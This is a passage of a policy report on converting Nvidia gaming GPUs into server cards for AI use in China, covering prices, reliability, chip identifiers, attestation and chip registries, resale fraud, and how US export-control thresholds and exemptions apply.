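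### What buyers pay

Prices for converted cards come from listings and news reports, and few buyers have published what they paid. The RTX 5090's launch price comes from The FPS Review, and the RTX PRO 5500's is an industry estimate that 정 reports.

| Product | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, US list price | October 2022 | $1,599 |
| RTX 4090 in China | November 2023 | Over $2,700 |
| RTX 5090, US list price | January 2025 | $1,999 |
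| RTX 4090 converted to 48 GB | About 2025 | $3,400 |
| RTX 4090D with 48 GB, resold by data centers | 2025 | Up to about $5,500 |
| H100 on China's black market | 2025 | $45,000 to $53,000 |
| RTX PRO 5500, official | December 2026 | About $11,000 |

To make a 48 GB card, a workshop needs a donor card, the $142 kit and $288 of extra memory chips. With a donor card at the US list price, the total is about $2,030, which leaves almost $1,400 out of a selling price of $3,400. With a donor card at the Chinese price of November 2023, the workshop keeps less than $300 for labour, testing and profit, and ruining one GPU in ten would use up nearly all of that. The prices come from different years, so no workshop may have faced exactly these margins, but they suggest that the business depends heavily on cheap donor cards.

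Judging by peak speed, a buyer needs about six RTX 4090s to match one H100 in training. At $3,400 each, six 48 GB cards cost $20,400, less than half the black-market price of an H100, and have 288 GB of memory in total, compared with the H100's 80 GB. They also draw 2 kilowatts more. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running them around the clock adds about $1,750 a year to the electricity bill, so the extra electricity would take 14 years to cancel out the saving on the purchase price.

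That calculation favours the converted cards because it leaves out their greater need for servers and cooling, and assumes that six linked cards work like one big card. That assumption hardly matters for running models that fit on a single card, but when training a large model, the performance lost by splitting the work across cards could easily cancel the saving.

Renting follows a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues put the hourly cost of an RTX 4090 cluster at a quarter of an A100 cluster's. The A100 peaks at 312 teraflops in 16-bit training, a little under twice the RTX 4090's 165, so the gaming cards cost roughly half as much per unit of peak speed.

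### Reliability and Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has called unsupported data-center GPUs a "nonstarter," and that applies at least as well to converted cards, whose boards it didn't design. The company has also said that stripped gaming cards are not a viable basis for AI clusters.

The Tsinghua run is a good reason to doubt the broad version of Nvidia's claim, since 96 gaming cards trained a useful small model for the price of a used car. The claim is more plausible for large clusters. Nvidia also earns more when customers buy its data-center products. That doesn't make the claim wrong, but it is a reason not to accept it on Nvidia's word alone.

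Nobody seems to have published failure rates for converted cards in use. The half-hour test in Russia and the burnt-out card at Northwest Repair are single cases, so neither shows how long a typical card lasts.

If the gaming cards ran for two to five years before needing repair, like the data-center GPUs in Reuters' report, a cluster of 4,000 would lose one every 4 to 11 hours on average. A cluster of 668 H100s, with the same peak training speed, would lose one every 26 to 66 hours. A failed card can stop the whole training run until someone removes it and restarts from the last saved copy, so the gaming cluster would need frequent saves and a good supply of spares. Failures disrupt a company much less if it runs a separate copy of a model on each card, because the other 3,999 cards keep working.

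A weak solder joint under a memory chip could cause errors without stopping a converted card, and many of those errors might affect a model during training before anyone suspected the hardware. Nvidia's *RTX 6000 Ada Generation Graphics Card* lists error-correcting memory, which would catch some of them.

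## Which identifiers survive when a chip changes boards

When a workshop moves a GPU to a new board, the old board's serial number stays behind, while any number stored in the silicon goes with the chip. MSI traced its RTX 5090s through serial number records, and a conversion breaks the link between such records and the GPU even if nobody lies. Anyone who sets up a chip registry, a record of who holds each controlled chip and where, therefore has to choose carefully which identifier to record.

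The table lists the main identifiers from the outside of the card inwards.

| Identifier | Who assigns it | Who can read it | Where it is after a conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carton and label | Card maker | Anyone with the box | Wherever the box went |
| Board serial number | Card maker, or Nvidia for its own boards | Anyone who can see the sticker; software on many professional cards | On the old board |
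| Data in the VBIOS and board memory | Nvidia and the card maker | Software on the computer | On the old board; the new one has its own |
| Marking on the package | Nvidia | Anyone who removes the cooler | On the chip |
| GPU UUID | Nvidia | Software on the computer | Very probably with the chip |
| Identity fused into the die | Nvidia | Software on the computer | In the chip |
| Attestation key | Nvidia | Nobody directly, but others can check signatures made with it | In the chip, on models that have one |

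### What stays with the old board

The serial number is the most convenient identifier for people who handle hardware. Nvidia's (2023) guide to finding it shows a sticker with a bar code on the card's rear plate, near the metal bracket. A warehouse worker or customs officer can read it without switching anything on. A server's administrator can often read the same number over the network, through a small management computer built into the machine. The guide's examples are data-center products such as the A100 and H100.

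Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi, a program that displays information about the GPUs in a computer, says the serial number the program reports matches the one printed on the board. Nvidia's *Device Queries*, a reference for programmers, also ties the number to the "device's board". The manual says that several GPUs on one board may share a serial number. A list of serial numbers therefore identifies boards, and it can be used to track GPUs only while each board keeps the GPUs it came with.

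Gaming cards are harder to read with software. The manual says nvidia-smi gives "very limited information" for most of the GeForce range. In *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user checked output that others had posted and found that GeForce boards always seemed to show "N/A" for the serial number. The check was informal, but it agrees with the manual. The user also pointed out that many companies make these boards, so their serial numbers would be unique only if Nvidia coordinated them. An RTX 4090's serial number is on its sticker and in its maker's records, so a registry based on that number would depend on people reading stickers.

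The board also stores data, including the VBIOS firmware. The VBIOS has to match the new board, so a converted card may run different firmware from its donor, and a board identifier in that firmware does not show where the GPU came from. Nvidia's boards also have an InfoROM, which stores the board's part number, configuration settings and fault history.

According to the manual, the InfoROM can also record the total time the driver has been running the GPU. If a workshop moves the GPU to another board, that record stays on the old one, so the buyer of the converted card can't use it to tell whether the GPU is nearly new or has spent three years in a server. It is unclear how much of this history gaming cards keep.

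### What moves with the chip

The GPU in an RTX 4090 is marked AD102-300-A1. This marking identifies only the model, so it can't distinguish one RTX 4090 from another, and reading it requires taking off the cooler and wiping away the thermal paste. The device ID that the firmware checks at start-up also identifies only the model.

The UUID, or universally unique identifier, does distinguish individual GPUs. The nvidia-smi manual describes it as "globally unique" and "immutable", and says it doesn't correspond to any label on the board. The program can list the UUID of every Nvidia GPU in a computer, and the forum user suggested using the UUID in place of the missing GeForce serial numbers. The Per Device Identifier, or PDI, is a 64-bit number that is also unique to each GPU.

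Nvidia's definitions don't specify where the UUID or PDI is stored. The word "immutable" doesn't settle this, because the manual also uses it for the board's serial number. Nvidia does tie the serial number to the board but the UUID and PDI to the GPU itself, which is better evidence. The UUID and PDI very probably come from data the manufacturer permanently fused into the die, in which case they would survive a conversion. Reading one GPU's UUID before and after a transplant would confirm this, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

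Even if the UUID survives, it has two weaknesses as a way to track GPUs. First, someone has to install the card in a working computer to read the UUID, which is slow for a customs officer with a pallet of sealed boxes. At an assumed five minutes a card, checking 4,000 cards would take about 333 hours. Second, software reports the UUID, and one copied from another GPU looks exactly the same, so a registry that receives a UUID over the internet has to trust the computer that sent it.

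### How attestation identifies a chip

Attestation deals with the problem of trust. Nvidia defines it as cryptographically verifying claims about hardware and software. On a GPU that supports it, the check works roughly like this:

1. A verifier, which is a program that the customer, Nvidia or someone else runs, sends the GPU a random number.
2. The GPU puts that number in a report, along with measurements (short fingerprints of its firmware and settings), and signs the report with a secret key held in the chip.
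3. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's certificate. It also confirms that the certificate leads back to Nvidia and that Nvidia hasn't revoked it.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for that driver and VBIOS version.

The random number prevents anyone from recording a good report and resending it. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what the verifier gets at the end, including a unique ID, the hardware model, and the driver and VBIOS versions. The list has no board serial number or location. Attestation can therefore establish which chip signed the report, but not who owns it or where it is. Proposed US laws on location checks are meant to fill that gap.

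*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a key fused onto the GPU and an on-die mechanism that verifies it. Both should move with the package. If a repair shop took the package off a dead H100 module and soldered it onto another genuine module, a verifier should still recognise the same chip. Using a board of the shop's own design would be harder, because these GPUs run only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

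The RTX 4090 appears to lack this feature. Nvidia introduced it with Hopper, the H100's generation, and kept it in Blackwell, the next data-center generation. The RTX 4090 is from the Ada generation. *GPU Claims* includes a check that the GPU is Hopper or the older Ampere, which an RTX 4090 would fail. This check is not conclusive on its own, because it also leaves out Blackwell and so may be out of date.

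Attestation may not work on the RTX 5090, even though it is a Blackwell product. Nvidia often leaves data-center features off its gaming cards, as it did with NVLink.

A GPU can fail attestation even if no one has reworked it. Nvidia explains in an advisory that it permanently switches off faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs so that the GPUs can keep working. This changes the measurements, which led older drivers to report attestation failures although nothing was wrong. A registry could reduce such false alarms because the verifier reports the signature and the measurements separately. A valid signature would still identify the chip even if the measurements were unexpected, and someone could investigate the mismatch later.

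*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that Nvidia has published no full specification of the system, so the paper pieces the design together from scattered sources. The lack of a specification makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well Nvidia has protected the keys.

A bigger limitation for export control is that Nvidia designed attestation for customers who rent a GPU and want to be sure the operator hasn't tampered with it. An honest operator wants to pass the check because passing attracts customers. The owner of a smuggled GPU would rather avoid the check and usually can, because the GPU computes just as well without it.

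### One card in a registry of board serials

Suppose a registry records each gaming card by its board serial number. A hypothetical RTX 4090 has the serial number B-1, and its GPU has the die identity D-1.

| Event | Where the GPU is | What the registry shows |
|---|---|---|
| A shop in Denver sells the card to a design studio | At the studio, on board B-1 | B-1, at the studio |
| The studio sells it to a trader, and neither reports the sale | With the trader, on board B-1 | B-1, at the studio |
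| A workshop strips the card and puts the GPU on a new board | At the workshop, on an unregistered board | B-1, at the studio |
| An AI company buys the converted card | At the AI company | B-1, at the studio |
| Someone sells the empty board as a used RTX 4090, and the buyer registers it | At the AI company | B-1, with the new buyer |

The registry is already out of date after the second event, but an inspector who found the card could still correct it by reading the sticker. After the conversion, that is no longer possible, and the registry has two errors: it lists serial number B-1, which no longer corresponds to a GPU, and it has no record of D-1, a working GPU. The last event makes the B-1 entry look more reliable, because a real buyer has confirmed it in good faith.

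The two errors also cancel out in the totals. The registry still shows one RTX 4090, and one does exist, so an official who compared the number of entries with Nvidia's sales would find nothing wrong. If every card that the factory in the Financial Times report took apart in December 2023 had been registered, the registry would have gained more than 4,000 false entries that month without its total changing. The total would become wrong only if the owners of the empty boards reported them as scrapped, because the registry would then subtract GPUs that were still running.

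An inspector is much more likely to find an empty board than the GPU missing from it. If 5 percent of the cards registered to a large company were empty boards, switching on 60 cards chosen at random would reveal at least one about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But visits to registered owners would not turn up the missing GPUs, because other people have them.

Legitimate repairs cause confusion too. If a technician moves a GPU from a cracked board to an undamaged one of the same model, the undamaged board's serial number now refers to a different GPU from the one it left the factory with, and the sticker doesn't show the change.

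### The same card in a registry of die identities

If the registry records D-1 instead, there is more work at the start. A shop can't copy the number from the box, and because Nvidia sells GPUs to card makers such as Asus and MSI, someone has to note which chip goes into which card and who buys the card.

After the conversion, the GPU still has the identity D-1. If anyone queries it in the AI company's server and sends the result to the registry, the result will show that the Denver studio's entry is wrong, and investigators can use the registry to find out who first bought the chip. The empty board can't return a die identity, so its buyer can't register it as a GPU. Both errors from the first registry can therefore be detected.

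But they are revealed only if someone queries the chip. The AI company can keep its servers off the internet and never contact the registry. The entry then still shows D-1 at the studio in Denver, and is no more accurate than the entry for B-1 was. If the registry's staff notice that D-1 hasn't reported for six months, they still can't tell whether the GPU has failed, is in storage, or is training a model in Shenzhen. Many gaming cards would also stop reporting, because their owners switch them off or replace them and put the old ones in drawers.

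An RTX 4090 also can't sign its response, so the registry would have to trust whoever ran the query. That might be good enough for a cloud company or second-hand dealer who wants to know where a card came from, but it would be of little use against an owner who wants to hide one. An H100 could sign its response, but its owner would still have to allow the query.

If both numbers were recorded, customs officers could scan the sticker on a boxed card, and anyone who later switched the card on could check whether its GPU was still the one registered with that board. A mismatch would suggest rework, though an ordinary repair could also cause one.

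### Empty boards and re-engraved GPUs

Fraudulent sellers in the second-hand market have already offered cards that have a serial number but no GPU, and cards whose GPU has a false marking. They were trying to deceive buyers, but the same cards would deceive an inspector who relied on appearance.

Tom's Hardware's *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip* describes an Asus card that a customer bought second-hand and couldn't get to display anything. The card looked normal from the outside, but when Alex, a technician at the repair shop Northridge Fix, opened it, he found no GPU or memory. He said the shop received such cards all the time. Some sellers now charge realistic prices for them, so buyers can't rely on a suspiciously low price as a warning.

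The article traces these boards largely to Chinese conversion workshops. This is plausible, because each conversion leaves behind this kind of board, but no one has shown where this one came from. Individuals can also strip cards. In an earlier case, someone bought a working RTX 4090 on eBay, removed its GPU and memory, and returned the card to the seller. A registry of board serials would have correctly recorded the sale, the return and the card's original owner, but not that the GPU was gone.

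False markings are harder to detect. The relabelled GPU that could not work on its Asus RTX 4090 board had the correct code for that card, AD102-300-A1. According to Club386's *This fake Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 looks scarily convincing*, it was really the chip from an RTX 3090, and the memory chips had false markings too. Tony of Northwest Repair, who received the card from a customer in 2026, needed a microscope to work this out. He had first looked for the usual signs of a stripped board, such as heat discolouration, but found none, according to heise online.

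Tony thought only a factory could do work of this quality, though he judged this from the finished product and didn't trace who made it. The customer had bought the card on eBay from someone who claimed to have got it in a pallet of Amazon returns.

Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* describes a similar fake that Northwest Repair had found earlier. The article says the older GPU's connections match those of the RTX 4090's GPU, which conflicts with the differences in wiring and power supply that heise online and UNIKO's Hardware reported. Neither fake worked, so the sellers must have counted on buyers being unable to test the card before paying.

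A fake that did start would be easier to detect with software than by eye, because the device ID would show the older model. An anonymous commenter on the Tom's Hardware article described a similar case. He wrote that he bought an RTX 4080 Super sold and shipped by Amazon itself, but received a cheaper RTX 4070 Ti. The serial numbers on the card and the box matched. His comment is weak evidence, but comparing labels could not have caught the mistake he describes.

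None of these reports gives a count, so the frauds may be rare among used RTX 4090s. But they show that a matching sticker, a normal appearance and even the right code on the GPU do not prove that a card is a real RTX 4090.

### How Bloomberg traced an intact rack

Serial numbers work much better on hardware that nobody has taken apart. Bloomberg reported on 27 November 2026 that two Chinese companies had installed restricted Blackwell chips at a data center in Shanghai, in a story Free Malaysia Today carried as *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). One of the companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, had a GB300 NVL72, a complete rack with 72 GPUs.

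According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and the rack's serial number appeared in documents submitted to Chinese regulators. Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, which showed that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer.

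Three days later Gigabyte said it had matched the serial numbers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). It still didn't name the customer, and it didn't know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. It said it would stop shipments if the customer had broken their agreement. Gigabyte believed it had sent the same customer further small shipments since.

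The trace succeeded because one serial number covered the whole rack and appeared in both the warranty database and Gigabyte's sales records. Shuoyao also had a reason to give the correct number, since a bank that accepts a rack as security wants to know which rack it can seize. Loan records can therefore serve as a registry of equipment, though they weren't created for that purpose. Reuters found up to $270 million of AI computing equipment in Chinese central bank records of borrowing by companies linked to the same businesswoman, Alice Huang. Much of it was listed at the same site.

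A converted RTX 4090 would be far harder to trace. The serial number that links the GPU to its first sale is on the original board, which the workshop has thrown away or sold. The new board may have no recognised maker or public warranty database, so investigators could have nothing to look up even if a lender had recorded its number accurately.

Even for the intact rack, the serial number showed only the two ends of the route, the sale to Malaysia and the loan in Shanghai. The reporters also found the number in a document, not on the rack itself. Querying the GPUs could provide a stronger check. According to the nvidia-smi manual, a GPU in such a system can report the serial number of the surrounding chassis as well as its own UUID. If Gigabyte had recorded the UUIDs before shipping, an inspector with access to the machine could tell whether all 72 original GPUs were still inside.

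## How US export rules treat gaming chips

US export controls classify a GPU mainly by how fast it calculates and whether it is a data-center product. Moving the GPU to a new board changes its use but not its speed, and the rules barely address gaming chips that someone other than the manufacturer turns into server parts. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are too fast for the exemption that covers most gaming cards. Nvidia made the RTX 4090D and 5090D just slow enough to qualify.

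### Total processing performance

The main measure of speed is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined it in the rule of October 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. TPP is therefore usually the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or with 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

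If a chip handles several bit lengths, the rules use the highest TPP, excluding speeds that assume sparsity. The RTX 4090 does 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 660.6 × 8 = 5,285. Its 16-bit speed gives the same answer, because the rate halves when the numbers double in length.

TPP uses the bit length of the numbers being multiplied, not of the running total, so it doesn't reflect the RTX 4090's slower rate in training. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, equal to the combined TPP of three RTX 4090s, but it takes six RTX 4090s to match an H100 in training.

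The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The bureau added it to stop Chinese buyers from getting round the limit by using many small data-center chips. The RTX 4090's density is 5,285 ÷ 608.5, or about 8.7.

### The exemption for chips outside data centers

The RTX 4090 escaped the first controls, in October 2022, because they covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. Its PCIe connection manages 64. A year later the bureau dropped the connection speed from the test and set two levels of control:

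| Category | A chip belongs here if it has |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

Another category, 4A090, covers computers and "electronic assemblies" that contain a 3A090.a chip. A graphics card is an assembly of this kind.

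A note to 3A090 exempts any chip that is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800. A gaming chip at or above 4,800 needs a licence for export to China, but its exporter may be able to use an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify the bureau, which has 25 days to review the sale with other agencies. If they don't object, the shipment can go ahead without a licence. Data-center chips in 3A090.a don't qualify for the exception.

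On paper, Nvidia could have kept selling the RTX 4090 in China by notification. It designed a slower card instead, which suggests it didn't expect the notifications to go through, or didn't want to depend on them.

The label "data center" can matter more than speed. Nvidia's datasheet lists the L40 at 362 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 2,900 and a density of 4.8. That puts it in 3A090.b. The RTX 4090D has the same die and a much higher TPP, but it is exempt because Nvidia sells it to gamers.

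### How Nvidia cut the "D" models to fit

Nvidia disabled more processing blocks on the RTX 4090D, leaving 114 instead of 128. The advertised clock speed is the same, so the card's TPP is 5,285 × 114 ÷ 128, or 4,707.

Nvidia left all the processing blocks on in the RTX 5090D and reduced only the speed of AI arithmetic. It advertises the card at 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity, compared with 3,352 trillion for the RTX 5090. Halving 2,375 to remove the speedup from sparsity and multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 4,750.

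| Card | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth | Status as a gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 1,008 GB/s | Licence or NAC |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 7.7 | 1,008 GB/s | Exempt |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 1,792 GB/s | Licence or NAC |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 6.3 | 1,792 GB/s | Exempt under 3A090 |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 4,750 | 6.3 | 1,344 GB/s | Exempt under 3A090 |

The D models fall 1 or 2 percent below the limit. But all of them have a performance density above 5.92, which would put them in 3A090.a, the same category as the H100, if there were no exemption for chips that aren't data-center products.

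The cuts also affect some kinds of AI work much more than others. The RTX 5090D does AI arithmetic 29 percent more slowly than the RTX 5090, which matters in training. But it reads its memory just as fast, so it should produce text for a single user at about the same speed. A limit on TPP does little to restrict that use.

### Amendments through November 2026

The exemption's wording has barely changed through several rounds of rule changes. In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* split the NAC exception in two. NAC still covers exports to China, while a new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers transfers between parties inside China and requires no notification. The rule also required NAC notices to include a data sheet or similar document showing the chip's intended purpose and how its seller markets it.

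The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reissued the whole 3A090 entry in February 2025. It kept the thresholds and changed the exemption only to limit it to processors, because 3A090 by then also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The 2025 entry also requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced chip is a 3A090.a data-center product unless they can show otherwise, for instance with a datasheet from an approved designer or a low enough transistor count. The lowest transistor limit is 30 billion, and the RTX 4090's die has 76.3 billion. The presumption applies only to these companies, so it covers a GPU when it is first made and packaged, not when a workshop solders it to a second board.

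In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The rule was written with Nvidia's H200 in mind, but the RTX 4090 and 5090 are also well below both limits. Applicants must meet demanding conditions, including tests by an independent American laboratory and a cap on shipments to China of half the product's US sales, so someone smuggling a few hundred RTX 5090s is unlikely to apply.

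The latest change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts the supply of chips to foreign data centers that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, narrows the ways some chip designers can overcome the factory presumption, and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced. The bureau's summary of the new rule mentions no change to the exemption for gaming chips.

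### Limits on memory bandwidth

The limit that best explains the RTX 5090D V2 comes from letters the government sent to chip companies in April 2025, not from 3A090. Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell China its H20, a data-center chip made for that market, or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds. Intel told its Chinese customers that a licence was necessary for chips with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB per second, input and output bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB per second, or a total of at least 1,700 GB per second.

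The original RTX 5090D exceeds the first of these limits, at 1,792 GB per second. The V2 has a 384-bit memory bus instead of a 512-bit one, so its bandwidth is 384 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,344 GB per second, which is within the limit. Adding 128 for its PCIe connection gives 1,472, which is also within the limit for the total. The RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card that Nvidia designed for China in the same year, reportedly had a bandwidth of 1,398 GB per second. Nvidia probably kept both cards just under the memory bandwidth limit deliberately, either because it believed that the letters covered gaming and workstation cards or because it didn't want to risk that they did.

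The January 2026 rule's figure of 6,500 GB per second is the upper limit at which an exporter has a chance of getting a licence, whereas 1,400 was the point at which an exporter began to need one. The 6,500 limit doesn't affect the V2, which is far below it and, as a gaming card, doesn't need a licence under 3A090 anyway.

Bandwidth limits reduce a card's value for running AI models. The V2 reads its memory 25 percent more slowly than the original, and doubling the memory with a clamshell board would not change that speed. However, bandwidth depends partly on the board and its memory chips, so a workshop might be able to raise it, unlike TPP. Nobody seems to have reported a converted V2 with its full 512-bit bus restored, and Nvidia may have disabled the unused part inside the chip.

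None of these limits applies to memory capacity. The thresholds in 3A090.a and 3A090.b use only TPP and density. The January 2026 rule requires applicants to report "copackaged DRAM capacity" but sets no maximum. Judging by its name, that figure covers memory inside the chip's package, such as HBM, but not the GDDR chips on a gaming card's board. An RTX 4090 with 48 GB therefore has the same export classification as one with 24 GB.

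### One GPU as a card, a loose package and a server part

Suppose again that a Denver studio sells its RTX 4090 to a trader. The gaming card falls under 4A090 because it is an assembly containing a 3A090.a chip. To send it to China, the trader needs either a licence or a NAC notification that draws no objection.

If the trader strips the card and posts only the GPU package, as one buyer told Gamers Nexus he does, the category changes to 3A090.a, but the requirement stays the same because the chip's TPP is still 5,285.

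A Chinese workshop then mounts the GPU on a two-slot board with a blower, and a dealer sells the card to an AI company for its servers. The TPP still hasn't changed, so the card is back in 4A090. But the marketing has changed, and the wording of the rules leaves it unclear whether the NAC exception still applies. The 2023 entry for 4A090 allows the exception if the *chip* inside is not designed or marketed for data centers. Nvidia designed and sold this chip for gaming, which suggests that the exception is still available. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security also described the exception as excluding *items* that are designed or marketed for data centers and meet the 3A090.a limits. The converted card is an item, and the dealer is marketing it for data centers, so this wording may exclude it.

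The same doubt has larger consequences for the slower RTX 4090D:

| Form | RTX 4090 GPU (TPP 5,285) | RTX 4090D GPU (TPP 4,707) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming card | Licence or NAC | Exempt |
| Loose package | Licence or NAC | Exempt |
| Converted card sold for servers | Licence; the exceptions may not apply | Exempt if Nvidia's marketing decides; in 3A090.a if the dealer's does |

The first reading of the bottom row is probably better. The exemption is part of an entry about integrated circuits, and the workshop has not redesigned the integrated circuit. The documents the Bureau of Industry and Security requires for a NAC notice also describe the product as its seller presents it. The exemption doesn't depend on what a buyer later does with the chip, so putting unmodified RTX 4090Ds in a server doesn't change their status. But the text doesn't specify whose marketing counts, and a prosecutor could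 argue that a workshop advertising server cards has made a new product.

### Why the rules exempt gaming chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2023 that it wanted to keep the new thresholds from covering a growing number of chips unrelated to data centers. Gaming GPUs get faster with each generation, so without an exemption, an export rule for AI chips would gradually cover more of them. That may happen anyway, since the exemption has a fixed ceiling. An RTX 5080 has a TPP of about 3,600 by Nvidia's advertised figures, so a successor one third faster would need a licence or a notification.

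The volume of trade is another reason. Makers ship around 12.5 million desktop graphics cards a quarter, and most go to gamers. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its January 2026 rule to add about 100 licence applications a year. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one application can cover a large order. But officials who had to examine ordinary gaming sales would have less time for shipments of data-center chips.

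Comments on the 2022 rule also raised a commercial argument. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that if broad controls kept American products out of the market, foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace them. The bureau replied that it shared concerns about controls that put US companies at a disadvantage. The warning was about the rule in general, but it applies especially to gaming cards, where blocking a sale does little for security.

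These rules depend on gaming chips being poor substitutes for data-center chips. The best evidence for this is that gaming chips have no NVLink and that the cards in the Tsinghua experiment slowed down as the cluster grew. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security described even the chips that qualify for the NAC exception as "less sensitive" and not deserving a presumption of denial.

### How conversion weakens the exemption

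Export rules that distinguish gaming products from data-center products make most sense if the two are hard to interchange. Part of the difference was physical, and conversion removes that part with a new board and some soldering. The factory that took apart over 4,000 cards in one month is the best evidence that this can be done in bulk.

The bureau's own reasoning also weakens the case for the exemption. It introduced performance density because many small chips can together match a restricted one, and so can many gaming chips. In the same document, it conceded that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could train large AI systems on the chips eligible for the NAC exception, which include the RTX 4090. The RTX 4090D's TPP is only 11 percent lower.

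The rules also count TPP per chip and don't limit how many chips a buyer can combine. A server with eight RTX 4090Ds has a total TPP of 37,656, more than that of two H100s, but it stays outside 4A090 because the Bureau of Industry and Security states that exempt chips don't count when officials classify the computer that contains them.

But conversion is a weaker argument against the exemption than it seems. The cards in the October 2026 workshop video were RTX 5090s, which are above the limit and already need a licence or a notification. Repealing the exemption would not affect them, since the problem there is smuggling. It would affect converted RTX 4090Ds and 5090Ds, and smaller cards such as the RTX 5080, but no one has published a count of those.

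The strongest evidence against the exemption may be the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that Chinese companies have been ordering and that needs no conversion. Nvidia reportedly plans to make 6 million of them. If the card relies on the exemption, as seems likely, its TPP must be below 4,800, so 6 million cards would have at most the combined TPP of 1.8 million H100s. They would be much less useful than that many H100s for training large models, and many may never be delivered, but even a tenth of the planned cards would far exceed anything documented at the workshops.

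### What US law reaches inside China

US export law covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Nvidia's GPUs are mostly made in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* covers items classified under 3A090 and 4A090. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's worldwide scope remained in place after the repeal in November.

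An RTX 4090 in Shenzhen is therefore still under US controls. If it got there lawfully, the ACA exception generally lets its owner sell it to another Chinese company without telling anyone, provided the buyer is not a military user or otherwise prohibited. If it was smuggled in, General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who knows that its export broke the rules to buy, sell, store, use or service it. The Bureau of Industry and Security reads "servicing" broadly, and elsewhere in the regulations the term includes testing, repair and reconditioning. The prohibition would very probably cover a workshop that knowingly converts smuggled RTX 5090s.

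US export rules mostly don't cover the RTX 4090D. It isn't classified under 3A090, so the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips doesn't apply to a card that went from a factory in Asia to a shop in China. Other controls, such as those on particular companies, might still apply to a sale.

The November 2026 rule comes closer to regulating what a chip is used for. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies when a data center gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, and it can apply to a later change of use even if the current holder had no part in the original export. The threshold equals about 2,270 RTX 4090s or 760 H100s. A chip stays under the rule when it is put into a foreign-made product, so the rule can still cover a harvested GPU on a Chinese board. However, the rule covers chips in 3A090 and products in 4A090, so a data center of RTX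 4090Ds appears to fall outside it at any size.

Enforcement is the bigger problem. Repairing and trading restricted GPUs is legal in China, and American officials can't inspect workshops in Shenzhen. They can prosecute people within reach of US courts and blacklist companies they can identify, but the workshops in this trade hide their names. Proposals such as the Chip Security Act aim to give officials better information about where chips are.

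### China's instruction against the RTX Pro 6000D

Chinese policy also affects demand for converted cards. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Several of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards.

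Nvidia might have struggled to sell the card anyway. Reuters reported in the same month that demand was lukewarm, partly because the RTX 5090 performed better and cost less than half as much on the grey market. This suggests a link between US limits and the workshop trade, because when Nvidia weakens a legal card to meet the rules, smuggled cards become more attractive.

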